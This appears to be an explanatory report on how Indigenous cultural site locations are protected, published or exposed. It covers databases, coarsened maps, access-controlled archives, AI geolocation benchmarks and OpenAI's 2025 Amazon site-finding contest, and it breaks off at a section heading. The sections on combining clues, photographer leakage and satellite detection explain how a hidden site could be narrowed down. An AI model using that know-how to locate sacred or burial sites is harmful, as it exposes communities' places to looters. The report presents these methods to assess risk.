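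The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation suggests some ways to reduce the risk of disclosure. An official can listen to an elder without taking notes, or look at a map and hand it back, so the agency has no record for anyone to request. But the agency must also document its decisions well enough for a reviewer to understand them, and a decision to move a road is harder to defend when the agency has written less down.

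Withholding locations can also cause harm. Gupta, Blair and Nicholas (2020), in *What We See, What We Don't See*, describe a couple in British Columbia who bought half an acre in 2014 to build a retirement home. When they began clearing trees, they found several small hills, and a neighbour who was an archaeologist told them these were probably burial mounds. A survey by the Stó:lō Resource Management Centre found up to thirty possible mounds on their lot and two neighbouring ones. In 2017, an archaeologist confirmed that a mound next door was a grave. The Ts'elxwéyeqw Tribe did not want any development on the land, and the couple could neither build nor sell.

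The mounds were not in the province's database, which then held more than 54,000 sites. Even if they had been, the couple might not have found out, because the archaeology office and the land title office did not share information and buyers had to know to ask. Disclosure would have protected these graves only if someone about to buy or clear the land had seen the record.

Sometimes people destroy a place even when they have a record of its importance. In May 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, one of which held evidence of human use going back about 46,000 years. The Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people had told the company how much the place mattered, and archaeologists had reported on it, but the company had a legal permit. More disclosure would not have saved the shelters, because their custodians had no power to refuse.

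Secrecy best protects a place from people who would need a map to find it, such as looters, and works badly against a landowner or mining company that already has a right to dig there. It is often best to tell only the few people who could damage the place by accident, and to tell them only what they need to know to avoid it. A certificate or a silent file can do this, whereas a public map gives everyone the same information.

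### Why publish at all?

Some communities want the public to see their places, because a people whose names and stories appear on no map can look as though it was never there, which helps anyone who disputes its claim to the land. Courts have also accepted stories as evidence. In *Delgamuukw v British Columbia*, a land claim by the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en peoples, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1997 that judges must give oral histories proper weight alongside written documents. To use that evidence, the claimants had to tell formal histories to outsiders in court.

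Teaching is another reason to publish on a community's terms. Kisha Supernant, a Métis archaeologist, is building a digital archive that combines scattered archaeological and historical records with Métis oral history. Gupta and colleagues write that Métis elders are developing categories that make sense to them, alongside standard archaeological ones, and that community members decide who has access. The archive is mainly meant to teach Métis people, so it can give them access without being open to everyone.

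Some places will be lost even if their locations are kept secret. Archaeologists have used a continental database to estimate how many sites in the southeastern United States rising seas could destroy, which they could not have done if every office had withheld its records. Cambridge University Press' *Why Archaeological Repositories and Data Publishers Care about being FAIR* argues that knowing what data exists, and where, is a step towards giving descendant communities authority over it. Like the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, the article puts CARE before FAIR.

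These are good reasons to publish something, but they seldom require making an exact location public. A sea-level study can work with approximate positions, and a child can learn a story from a map that only the family can open. Land claims are the hardest case, because a people may have to show exactly where its ancestors lived.

### Who controls Canada's site databases?

Communities can choose what to publish only if they control the records, and in Canada they mostly don't. The country has no federal archaeology law, so each province and territory keeps its own inventory of sites. Gupta, Blair and Nicholas found that these governments treat the databases as their property, although commercial firms working ahead of construction projects now collect most of the data. The Northwest Territories' licence names the government as owner of the property rights in its database, and archaeologists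 need written consent to display or copy any of it.

Access to records differs by province. New Brunswick releases records only on request, and archaeologists working there must buy the predictive models that the province built from those records. Newfoundland and Labrador has agreements to share relevant records with Indigenous governments. British Columbia's online system is open to First Nation governments, but also to archaeologists, property owners, land-title professionals and resource extraction companies. The First Nations have no say in how much the other users see.

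Some First Nations must agree to share information about archaeology on their territory before a government will let them see its records. The information they share then goes into a database that the government controls under copyright. Gupta, Blair and Nicholas prefer the OCAP principles to CARE here because CARE gives Indigenous peoples authority to control data, while OCAP also requires that they own and possess it.

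The later study by Gupta and colleagues describes the "hidden labor" that results. A First Nation in British Columbia manages the data for its reserve, but it depends on the province for data on the rest of its traditional territory. The province keeps site forms, permit reports and the map inventory in three separate databases. Student theses and historical archives are kept elsewhere. A First Nation that wants to know what archaeologists have learned about one bay may need permission from several institutions, and then has to make sense of files in different formats.

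Andrew Martindale and Supernant, who co-wrote the study, helped build a partial remedy, a private map that lets First Nations researchers find what university archaeologists have compiled about a place without knowing the province's site codes. The map runs on Google Maps and a university's servers, and the study calls it imperfect and temporary. In OCAP's terms, it gives First Nations better access but not possession.

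### Showing a square instead of a point

Coarsening means publishing a location at reduced precision. The Digital Index of North American Archaeology does this with its site records. It contains more than 800,000 records from state and federal offices in the United States, according to *Open Context in a Changing Context* (Kansa and Kansa, 2026). The index belongs to Open Context, a data publishing service that the two archaeologists founded.

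The index never receives the exact location of a site. It shows each site only to within a 20-by-20-kilometre square and keeps the site's official code. Software then searches for that code in journal articles, government notices and other archives, and links the results to the site's record. Cambridge University Press published a map of 2,437 sites that the index had linked this way.

A square covers 400 square kilometres, nearly four times the area around Cibecue in which Basso mapped 296 Apache place names. At the same density, it would contain more than 1,100 named places, so someone who had only the square would have a lot of ground to search. The index doesn't contain the exact coordinates, so a hacker can't steal them from it. This is an advantage over a database that stores the coordinates but hides them from the public.

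The official code weakens the protection of publishing only an approximate location, because it can lead to an old article that describes the site as a cave above a bend in a river. A patient reader could combine that description with the square published in the index to find the site, though neither is enough alone. An AI system that infers locations from clues could do the same much faster. The square also offers less protection where only one or two places fit the description.

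Coarsening a location to a large map square doesn't help a road builder avoid the site, because the square can contain a whole town. Someone still has to hold the exact location and answer questions about it.

### Sending people to the custodians

The Digital Index is also a finding aid. A user searches the open records, finds that a site exists, and follows a link or contact details to whoever holds the full file. The user then has to apply for access under that holder's rules. About 1,500 of the index's records connect to the Digital Archaeological Record, an archive at Arizona State University that can restrict access to its files.

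Open Context's *FAIR + CARE Data Principles* explains that the service avoids leaks by not storing sensitive data, even behind a login. Kansa and Kansa add that the service has neither the staff to judge requests nor the legitimacy to decide what is sensitive in an Indigenous community. This is a sensible division of work because it lets the index be open while someone else is responsible for refusing requests.

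A finding aid can't ensure that the right person controls access to the records it points to. For most American sites, the full file is in a state office or a university archive, and the tribe whose ancestors lived at the site may have no part in deciding who sees it. An index entry that sends people to a state archaeologist supports confidentiality, but it supports Indigenous data sovereignty only if the archaeologist has to ask the tribe before sharing the file.

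### Logins by role, and maps of stories

Mukurtu is free software for community archives that grew out of work with the Warumungu people in Australia's Northern Territory. It lets a community build its own rules into the archive:

1. The community creates "cultural protocols", such as one for women and one for a particular family.
2. Stewards enrol people in the protocols that apply to them.
3. Whoever adds a recording attaches one or more protocols to it, and chooses whether a viewer must belong to all of them or only one.
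4. When people log in, they see the recordings that their protocols allow, along with anything the community has made public.

Access protocols are much better than a single "Indigenous content" category because they can keep a women's story from men and a family's story from other families. They also keep people from accidentally opening something they shouldn't see. But a woman who is entitled to watch a recording can still film her screen, and the software can't detect who else is in the room. If a steward enrols the wrong person, that person gains access to everything under the protocol.

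Terrastories is free mapping software that developers first made with the Matawai, a Maroon people in Suriname. A community attaches recordings of storytellers to places on a map and can limit some recordings to people with a login. The map can run on a local computer with no internet connection, so a community in a remote area can use it and web crawlers can't reach it. But anyone who copies the computer's files might get everything, and crawlers may be able to reach the map if the community later puts it online.

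Ngāi Tahu's atlas, Kā Huru Manu, shows a name on its public map only if the local councils have approved it. It leaves other names off the map rather than putting them behind a login, so visitors can't find them by guessing a password. If a council later changes its mind about a published name, the tribe can delete its own entry but not other people's copies.

### Labels that travel with a recording

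Traditional Knowledge Labels suit recordings that a community can't withhold or control through copyright. The community agrees on a label's wording, and the archive that holds the recording displays the label. The labels come from Local Contexts, which Jane Anderson and Kimberly Christen founded in 2010.

Gupta and colleagues describe a Passamaquoddy war song in the US Library of Congress whose catalogue page has three labels in Passamaquoddy and English. One concerns attribution, another allows educational use, and the third, *Ma yut monuwasiw*, means "This is not sold". The library has also put the text of the labels into the part of the catalogue record that software can read. An institution that finds Indigenous material before the community has written any labels can post a Notice, which tells users that the community has an interest in the material.

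Labels can help well-meaning people avoid mistakes. A teacher who finds the song learns that she may play it in class, and a film-maker learns not to sell it. The discussions also help a community work out its own rules. But a label is only a request, so it can't stop anyone from downloading the song.

A label offers even less protection against software than against people, because a crawler can collect a song and the text of its label and ignore what the label means. Kansa and Kansa report that people account for only a small part of the traffic to Open Context, and that AI companies' bots now visit it as well as search engines' bots. No widely accepted standard yet exists for describing data that matters to Indigenous communities, so Open Context has no way to tell a search engine how to treat such data.

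People can also avoid the label by making a new copy. Csoba DeHass, Collins and colleagues, in *Ethical Considerations in the Use of 3D Technologies*, describe how museum visitors photograph objects on display and turn the pictures into 3D models, a practice known as "guerrilla scanning". Some give the models away because they believe heritage should be open to all, and others sell them for use in video games. Copying Indigenous objects this way may be legal, but it bypasses the community completely. A visitor with a phone could do the same to a carved rock. The new file would have no label, and the phone might add the location.

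### CARE across a whole continent

The Digital Index shows how hard it is to apply CARE to records that already exist. Its data covers the ancestral lands of many hundreds of Indigenous communities, and government offices gathered much of it long before anyone expected archaeologists to ask for consent. Kansa and Kansa accept that a small team can't build trust with each community. They describe progress on Indigenous data sovereignty as "painfully slow", although they have worked on the subject since before Open Context opened in 2006.

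Open Context now endorses CARE in its policies and asks contributors to work with communities before they submit data. For older collections, it relies on the contributor's judgement about what might do harm. This is probably the most a small publisher can do, but it leaves archaeologists to decide on behalf of people they may never have met. Publishing less precise locations makes their mistakes less dangerous, but it does not provide the collective consent that CARE requires.

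Larger efforts include the FAIR+CARE Cultural Heritage Network, whose four co-directors presented its work with tribal preservation offices, government agencies and archives in a May 2026 conference talk, *What do the FAIR and CARE Principles Mean*. The publisher of a continental database might consult regional bodies that speak for several tribes, which would reduce the number of organisations to consult from hundreds to dozens. But some tribes would surely object to having another body speak for their places.

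Terms are much easier to agree on before anyone collects the data. The Łı́ı́dlı̨ı̨ Kų́ę́ First Nation, a Dene community in Canada's Northwest Territories, licenses researchers who want to work on its land. According to Gupta and colleagues, the community's review committee asks applicants what equipment they will install, how often they will travel there and how they will remove everything afterwards. The First Nation co-owns all the raw data, so it has a claim to the exact location of a site from the day a researcher records it.

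## How do AI systems work out where cultural content belongs?

A community can keep a site's coordinates out of every public record, but software may still estimate them from a holiday photograph, an old land deed or a satellite image. Geolocation means working out where on Earth an image, text, recording or object belongs. An inferred location is one that a system works out from clues when none of its sources states it. Because nobody disclosed the location, there is no leak to trace and no file to take down. But inferred locations are often wrong, sometimes by a whole continent, and the danger to a hidden place depends on how large the errors usually are.

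### Three ways to locate a photograph

Classification divides the map into cells. Developers train a neural network on photographs with known locations. Given a new photograph, the network scores every cell, and the system returns the one with the highest score. One such classifier comes with OpenStreetView-5M, a collection of about five million street-level images, and has 11,399 cells. Its cells are smaller where the collection has more images, so even a correct answer for a region with few images identifies only a large area.

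Retrieval systems locate a photograph by finding the most similar one in a database of located photographs and copying its coordinates. To compare photographs, the system turns each one into a long list of numbers, with similar-looking pictures getting similar lists. The result can be accurate to a few metres if the database includes a photograph of the same rock taken from the same path. If it doesn't, the system still returns the coordinates of the closest match, which may be a similar rock in another country.

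A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can locate a photograph without a database of located photographs because it has learned from a huge general collection what road markings, fences and trees look like in different places. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, had volunteers check 861 such clues in 310 images. Models generally scored higher when given one, two or three of these clues along with the image. Without this help, they can miss visible clues. In one test, GPT-4o overlooked the trees and the style of fencing while searching the web, and gave the wrong answer. With web search switched off, it used both clues and answered correctly.

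Newer systems mix these methods or add to them. GeoRanker, for example, retrieves a shortlist of candidate locations and then ranks them. The system in *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a location that fits the photograph. Each run can end somewhere different, so several runs show how ambiguous the photograph is. The runs agreed closely for a photograph of the Cloud Gate sculpture in Chicago, but for a forest track in Québec, one of the three runs illustrated in the paper ended on the wrong continent, because southern Scandinavia has similar forest.

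### How far off is a guess?

Researchers score a guess by its great-circle distance, the length of the shortest path over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location. If the two points have latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, their latitudes differ by Δφ and their longitudes by Δλ, and the Earth's radius R is about 6,371 km, the distance is:

d = 2R × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2) )

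Most studies report the share of guesses that fall within 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km of the true location, which roughly correspond to a neighbourhood, a city, a region, a country and a continent. These shares are more useful than an average error, because a few guesses on the wrong continent can make the average large even when hundreds of others are close.

Qian and colleagues compared 13 models in 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. When it had to choose between four countries, most of them neighbours, it chose correctly for 68.4% of images. The harder questions came from videos in which people solve location puzzles step by step. On images from YouTube, mostly of Europe and the Americas, Gemini with web search came within 1 km for 65.6%, compared with 63.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 with web search and 39.3% for Claude Opus 4 without it. Somebody had already solved every puzzle,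 so every image contained enough clues for a solution, unlike many ordinary photographs.

In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more ordinary pictures, using 4,536 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and 5,000 street-level images from OpenStreetView-5M. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each system placed within each distance. For the GeoRanker results, the database excluded all pictures by the people who took the test photographs, which made a large difference to the results.

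| System | Pictures | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Flickr | 24.3 | 41.0 | 54.9 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Flickr | 17.2 | 29.0 | 40.3 | 56.3 | 71.3 |
| GeoRanker | Flickr | 12.1 | 24.4 | 38.2 | 59.6 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Flickr | 3.0 | 13.2 | 24.5 | 43.4 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Street-level | 7.0 | 15.7 | 37.2 | 64.5 | 84.6 |
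| GPT-6.1 Sol | Street-level | 6.1 | 11.7 | 26.8 | 53.4 | 77.5 |
| GeoRanker | Street-level | 0.0 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 40.9 | 72.5 |

The street-level scores at 1 km probably overstate how well the models infer location. Jiang and colleagues found legible GPS coordinates printed on 274 of the 5,000 images, and a model that can read them doesn't need to infer anything. Gemini placed 348 images within 1 km, so most of those answers may have come from the printed coordinates.

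The Flickr results look more like inference. If the models had memorised the photographs' coordinates, many of their answers should have been almost exact, but Gemini came within 10 metres for only 0.55% of the photographs and GPT-6.1 Sol for 0.53%.

### Recognising the photographer instead of the place

The precaution with GeoRanker's database was necessary because a system can locate a test photograph correctly without recognising the place. One person's photographs often share a camera, a style and a part of the world, so if the system's training data or database includes others by the same photographer, it can match the test photograph to those and copy their location. Jiang and colleagues call this photographer leakage. In OpenStreetView-5M, 98.2% of the test images come from photographers who also contributed training images, and in the Flickr test the figure is 75.3%.

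To measure the effect, the team rebuilt the OpenStreetView-5M data so that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test images. They also made a control set of the same size by deleting training images at random. PLONK, which generates locations in a similar way to Wei and colleagues' system, identified the right country for 73.2% of test images after training on the control set, but for 46.6% when the photographers were separated. Simple retrieval fell from 69.6% to 42.4%, and the 11,399-cell classifier from 59.3% to 20.3%. Deleting images at random changed the results by at most 1.24 percentage points, so the amount of training data can't explain drops this large.

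The rankings changed too. On the street-level images, PLONK had ranked first of 11 methods, Gemini 3.8 Flash fourth and GPT-6.1 Sol sixth. Once the team separated the photographers, PLONK fell to fourth, while Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol took the top two places with unchanged scores. On the Flickr photographs, GeoRanker fell from first to third. Using the standard rankings to judge privacy risks would have overstated the threat from specialised systems and understated the threat from chatbots that anyone can use.

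Wei and colleagues report that, on the standard OpenStreetView-5M data, their system identifies the right country for 83.4% of images and the right city for 24.6%. Photographer leakage probably inflates both figures.

Leakage makes geolocation tests unreliable, and someone looking for a hidden site could also exploit it. Suppose a visitor deletes the location tag from a picture of a carved rock but leaves the tags on forty other pictures from the same trip. A retrieval system with those forty in its database might use them to estimate where the untagged picture was taken. Removing the tag from only the sensitive picture is therefore weak protection.

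### Where photographs are scarce

Geolocation systems do worst in places that few people photograph, including many discussed in this literature. The evidence for a gap between city and countryside is mostly indirect. *Pinpoint* (2026) notes that the standard Flickr collections over-represent English-speaking, densely populated regions. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested models on photographs of landmarks, found significantly smaller errors in Europe than elsewhere and suggests that models may do disproportionately well in cities. In South America and Africa, the models were often imprecise but usually chose the right part of the world.

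The Flickr and street-level results in the table fit this pattern. Gemini placed 41.0% of the Flickr photographs within 25 km but only 15.7% of the street-level images. People tend to post pictures of things worth seeing, while a camera on a car also records long stretches of empty road. But the two collections differ in other ways, so the difference in results doesn't measure the gap between city and countryside.

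Regional differences can be even larger. Qian and colleagues took some of their images from the Chinese video site Bilibili, mostly of places in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search placed only 6.4% of them within 1 km of the correct location, about a tenth of its score on the YouTube images. The team attributes this to regional bias in the models, though the Bilibili puzzles may also have been harder. *GeoContext* (2026) reports that Mapillary, a volunteer collection of street-level images, has dense coverage in Western Europe and North America. Coverage is thin where the law restricts such photography or there are few contributors, and the largest gap is in mainland China.

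A scarcity of photographs helps protect a remote site, but a single photograph with a known location in a database can be enough for a retrieval system to find the same spot again, even if few pictures exist of the surrounding land.

### From words to coordinates

Software usually locates a text in two steps. Place-name recognition picks out the words that name places, for example by working out whether "Lincoln" is a president or a city. Geocoding then looks up each name in a gazetteer, which is a list of places with their coordinates, and chooses between places that share a name. A large language model can skip both steps and generate coordinates from the associations between names and places it learned in training.

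*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (Mioduski, 2025) compared these approaches on grants that describe land by its creeks, paths and neighbours. Mioduski scanned a printed volume with summaries of 5,471 grants from 1695 to 1732, none of which gives coordinates, and drew 125 at random as a test set. Historians had already mapped the boundaries of 43 of these, and Mioduski used the centre of each mapped area as the right answer. The table gives the results for the main methods.

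| Method | Mean error (km) | Median error (km) | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, five answers combined | 19.2 | 12.2 | 34.9% |
| o3, one answer | 23.4 | 14.3 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.5 | 25.4 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Google's geocoder | 37.2 | 34.2 | 16.3% |
| A professional analyst's program | 71.4 | 60.2 | 4.7% |
| Place-name recognition and a gazetteer | 79.0 | 59.5 | 7.0% |
| Centre of the county in the text | 80.3 | 70.5 | 4.7% |

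The analyst was a freelancer who spent about six hours on a program for all 43 grants and earned $140, so a historian might have done better. The o3 method with five answers cost about 20 cents a grant. The models may also have seen the historians' maps in training. Mioduski checked for one form of memorisation by hiding the landowners' names, and the mean error rose only from 19.2 to 20.6 km. This suggests o3 mostly used the descriptions of the land, but the maps may still have helped. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

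Geocoding went wrong when the meaning of a place name had changed. One grant mentions St. Paul's Parish, a church district in central Virginia. The software picked out "St. Paul" and matched it to the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km away. Access to Google's geocoder made GPT-4.1 less accurate for a similar reason. If the first lookup returned the wrong place, the model sometimes included it in the average it gave as its final answer. Grants that described a boundary only by neighbours and paths, with no clear place name, had median errors of more than 70 km.

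Many Indigenous stories would probably be hard to locate this way, since the names in them may not be in any gazetteer. They become easier to locate when a community publishes an atlas such as Kā Huru Manu. Descriptive names like those at Cibecue can help even a system that has no gazetteer.

The Virginia grants also mention Indigenous places, although Mioduski wasn't looking for them. One boundary runs to "the Nottoway Path", and another begins on a path that leads to an "Indian towne". Anyone who locates such a grant also learns roughly where the path or town was. Mioduski considers the privacy risk small, because the coordinates describe old property boundaries, and hopes the method will help historians study how Indigenous peoples lost their land. Both points are reasonable for these documents, but the same method would also work on a missionary's diary that describes the way to a burial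 ground.

The errors are still large for anyone trying to find a particular spot. Half of the best method's answers were more than 12.2 km from the centre of the grant. A circle with that radius covers about 470 square kilometres, slightly more than a square in the Digital Index of North American Archaeology. In this test, a written description alone would often have narrowed a search to an area about as large as the one archaeologists already consider safe to publish.

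### Finding sites from above

Software can also search for a site directly, without a photograph or text about it. Archaeologists have searched aerial and satellite images by eye for decades. For forested land they use laser scans, in which an aircraft fires pulses at the ground and times the reflections. Some pulses pass through gaps in the leaves, so a computer can remove the trees and show the shape of the ground beneath, including mounds and ditches. Bellat, Orellana Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Applications in Archaeological Practices*, reviewed 135 articles published between 1997 and 2022 and found that automatic detection of structures was one of the two most common uses of machine learning. OpenAI has since run a public contest to find sites in the Amazon.

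In *AI-ming backwards*, Pistola, Orrù and colleagues (2025) checked an AI system's suggested sites on the ground. They were searching the Abu Ghraib district, west of Baghdad, for tells, which are mounds formed over centuries as people rebuilt mud-brick settlements on the same spot. Farms, canals and buildings have destroyed many tells since the 1960s, so the team used American CORONA spy satellite photographs from 1960 to 1972 as well as modern images.

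The model labels each pixel of an image as part of a tell or not. It had already been trained on the outlines of 4,934 sites elsewhere in southern Iraq. The team trained it further on images of Abu Ghraib, using 88 places where archaeologists suspected a tell and 120 random places without one. In a test on 20 images the team had held back, the best version classified 18 correctly. It then produced maps of where undiscovered tells were likely, and archaeologists compared the maps with their own list.

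In January 2023 and January 2024, the archaeologists visited 96 candidate sites and confirmed 81 of them, mainly by finding ancient pottery on the surface. They confirmed 77 of the 88 candidates they had chosen by studying the images themselves, and four of the eight that the model had suggested. The model's eight suggestions were all places that the archaeologists had missed, so its lower success rate doesn't show that it is worse than an archaeologist. Nobody surveyed the rest of the district in the same way, so the number of tells that both missed is unknown.

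Four new sites is a modest result, but the archaeologists would not otherwise have visited those places, where nothing of the mounds remained above ground. An old photograph can therefore reveal a place that is no longer visible on the ground. Pistola and colleagues also published the coordinates of all four sites. Looters have less to gain from these sites because they are damaged, but publishing the coordinates of an intact burial ground would be much more harmful.

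The method works for tells (settlement mounds) because they have a recognisable shape and archaeologists have mapped thousands of them. Pistola and colleagues expect sites without mounds to be much harder to detect, because they have no common shape and few labelled examples exist. This kind of model has nothing to detect at a spring or bare hill that matters because of what an ancestor did there, unless people have also left traces on the ground.

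Custodians could use similar software to monitor sites they already know. Tadesse, Bartette and colleagues (2026), in *Satellite-Based Detection of Looted Archaeological Sites Using Machine Learning*, trained models to tell looted sites from preserved ones among 1,943 known sites in Afghanistan. The best model scored 0.926 out of 1 on a measure that counts both false alarms and missed looting. It depended on hand-drawn outlines of the sites, without which the models' scores fell by at least 0.3. This favours custodians, who know where a site begins and ends.

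### What happens when clues combine

Each of these methods often leaves a large area to search, but a searcher can combine them. In an invented example, a public index shows a rock shelter only as a 20-by-20-kilometre square, which covers 400 square kilometres. An old article mentions that the shelter is in sandstone, and a geological map shows sandstone in 10% of the square. A visitor's photograph from the entrance shows a distinctive peak on the horizon. A computer model of the terrain shows that the peak looks like that from only 5% of the square. Together, the two clues leave:

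400 km² × 0.10 × 0.05 = 2 km²

The index, the article and the photograph each seemed safe to publish, and none of them includes the shelter's location. Somebody could search 2 square kilometres on foot in a few days. If named places were as dense there as they are around Cibecue, the area would contain only about six of them.

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, meaning here that the sandstone areas are as likely as the rest of the square to have the right view of the peak. Real clues are often related. If the sandstone forms the high ground, and the peak is visible only from high ground, every spot with the right view might be on sandstone. Knowing about the sandstone would not narrow the search further, and 20 square kilometres would remain. The clues can also overlap less than independence predicts, which would leave a smaller area than calculated.

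A wrong clue is more serious. If an archive has attached the photograph to the wrong shelter, the right one may lie outside the 2 square kilometres, and the calculation won't reveal the error. If the article has a 90% chance of being right, the photograph has an 80% chance, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are right is only 72%. A single pair of coordinates doesn't show this uncertainty. Mioduski lists the lack of any measure of uncertainty among the problems with the models' answers.

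A wrong clue also doesn't protect the shelter for long. A patient searcher can look everywhere that fits at least one of the clues, which is 40 + 20 − 2 = 58 square kilometres. That area is only about a seventh of the original square, and it has a 98% chance of containing the shelter. People who trust the first answer may dig in an unrelated place that matters to someone else.

A searcher might not need the clues if the site has a recognisable shape. The Abu Ghraib model can process about ten images in less than a second, and each of its training images covered 4 square kilometres. At that speed, it could scan a 400-square-kilometre area in about ten seconds. Many of its suggestions would be wrong, but a person could check a short list much faster than the whole area. An archive that publishes a less precise location therefore needs to consider what else the public can find out about the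 site, and what the site looks like from above.

### Has anyone tested Indigenous cultural sites?

A search found no studies that measure how accurately AI systems geolocate Indigenous cultural sites specifically, though some may exist. The closest is *Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026), which tested seven models on 499 registered heritage sites in the Philippines. Most of these are churches, houses, monuments and other structures that the state already lists publicly. For the location questions, models chose between four large areas of the country, so even a correct answer could leave a site's location uncertain by hundreds of kilometres. Models did worse with only a photograph than with the site's name. Only 58 of the sites are in Mindanao, the southern region where many of the country's Indigenous people live, because the team couldn't find enough photographs.

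Two other studies address related questions. *GeoArena* (2025) illustrates how models reason with a photograph of the Māori rock carvings at Lake Taupō, a popular attraction that dates from 1980. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the carved face and the cliffs, and gave the year and the artist. This shows that a model can describe a famous place accurately, but it is a single example. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could identify 750 museum objects from photographs. The models got the title, culture, period, origin and maker all correct for between 2.1% and 7.9% of the objects, and their wrong answers tended to fit the object's style. One model correctly named the American factory that made a dish but assigned the dish to European culture. A model could similarly attribute one people's carving to a neighbouring people who work in the same style, and so place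 it in the wrong territory.

The general results show that widely available models can often place an ordinary photograph in the right city or region, sometimes within a kilometre, and can use a written description of land that has no modern address. These results can't show how likely a model is to find a particular hidden site. Most sensitive places are probably harder than average to find, because few people have photographed them and their names may not be online. But most of these tests give a model one picture and one attempt, whereas a person looking for one site can try every photograph of it, add old texts and satellite images, and then go there to check.

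The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues told the models they had to give their best guess, whereas a commercial product may refuse to answer.

A community therefore can't judge the risk of publishing a particular photograph from average results. It could first test the photograph and its planned caption on a model, but sending the picture to a company's chatbot would disclose it to that company. A model that runs on the community's own computer avoids this problem, but such models can be much weaker. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which anyone can download, placed 3.0% of the Flickr photographs within 1 km, compared with 24.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the downloaded model finds the site, the photograph is clearly unsafe to publish, but if it fails, a stronger model might still succeed.

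## What happened when OpenAI asked the public to find archaeological sites in the Amazon?

From 15 May to 29 June 2025, OpenAI ran the OpenAI to Z Challenge, a contest that invited the public to use its AI models to find unrecorded archaeological sites in the Amazon rainforest. The name refers to the "Lost City of Z", a legendary settlement that the British explorer Percy Fawcett disappeared looking for in 1925. Entrants combined laser scans, satellite images and old texts to narrow down a location, and the best won large cash prizes.

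Brazilian archaeologists objected within two weeks, mainly because nobody had consulted the people who live in the search area. OpenAI's main defence was that all the data was already public. Almost any developer whose system infers locations from open sources could use the same defence.

### What entrants had to do

On its contest page, OpenAI (2025) asked entrants to use its o3, o4-mini or GPT-4.1 models to identify "possibly hidden" sites. The search area was mainly in Brazil but extended to the edges of the forest in seven other countries and French Guiana. OpenAI suggested satellite images, published laser scans, colonial diaries, documentaries and archaeological papers as sources, and mentioned "Indigenous historical records". Anyone who predicted a site had to give its coordinates and check them by two independent methods. Entrants could instead offer a new historical argument or a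 new way of searching.

OpenAI's *Checkpoints* (2025), an optional guide for entrants, divided the work into stages:

1. Download a laser scan or satellite image and ask a model to describe the ground.
2. Combine two public sources to find at least five unusual places, and record the position of each. A script that repeated the search had to find the same five to within 50 metres. Entrants who managed this earned $100 of credit for OpenAI's models.
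3. Choose the best candidate, support it with a passage from a diary or an "oral map", and compare it with a known archaeological feature.
4. Write two pages on the place's cultural context, its possible age and purpose, and a plan to survey it "with local partners".

The 50-metre rule tested only whether a search was repeatable, so a script could pass by returning the same five wrong locations every time. The rule also meant that entrants produced precise points, whereas the Digital Index of North American Archaeology shows the public only 20-by-20-kilometre squares. The guide encouraged entrants to post their progress on social media, where an OpenAI account might mention them, and gave no advice about withholding coordinates.

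Local partners come up only in the last stage, after the entrant has chosen a place and written an account of what it was. Under free, prior and informed consent, entrants would talk with those partners at the beginning.

The top three prizes were $250,000, $100,000 and $50,000. OpenAI also offered $1,000 of credit to each of five entrants who published their working early. Public Seminar's *Data Sovereignty vs. Digital Prospecting* reports more than 2,500 teams.

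### A hundred points and none for consent

An entry first had to pass a rules check. It needed at least two verifiable public sources, with links that opened without a paywall or login, and could not contain plagiarised or disallowed material. Judges then awarded up to 20 points each for depth of evidence, clarity, reproducibility, novelty and presentation.

The rubric listed laser scans, satellite images, historical texts and "oral maps" under depth of evidence. OpenAI didn't define an oral map, but the term most naturally means a spoken account of where places are, like the Māori songs and chants that Taonui also called oral maps. An entrant could therefore gain points for using a people's oral tradition to find a site, whether or not that people had agreed. The rubric had no item for permission or possible harm. Someone who spent all six weeks talking to one community would have earned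 points for it only if the talks produced evidence for the entry.

The rule about open links gave some protection to communities that keep their recordings behind a login, because an entrant couldn't count such a recording as one of the two required sources. But it didn't protect communities whose stories a missionary or anthropologist had published long ago, so the communities with the least control over their knowledge were the most exposed.

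OpenAI promised to score entries first on archaeological impact, but none of the five scoring categories measured it. In *Disciplinary Legitimation in Open-Source Code Challenges for Archaeology*, student researchers Raina and Filip used software to look for common themes in hundreds of the entries. Their preliminary results show that entrants repeatedly presented AI as a way to search for sites more efficiently and save labour. Raina and Filip concluded that such work needs frameworks based on consent.

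The contest page names no licence for the entries. Regattieri (2025), in *Unpacking OpenAI's Amazonian Archaeology Initiative*, reports that they came under CC0, a legal tool for permanently giving up one's rights in a work. Entrants could give up only their own rights, so CC0 couldn't cancel any right that a community had in a story. But later users could still read CC0 as permission to do what they liked with the file.

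Regattieri, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, sees the whole contest as product development, with the Amazon as a hard test of skills that would also be useful in mining, industrial farming and logistics. OpenAI was open about part of this in its guide, which urged developers to "push the boundaries of what is possible with OpenAI o3". Regattieri offers no evidence that OpenAI trained later models on the entries. Even if it didn't, the winners received money and OpenAI received publicity, while the contest page offered nothing to the communities in the search area, which is hard to reconcile with the CARE principle of collective benefit.

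### The archaeologists' letter

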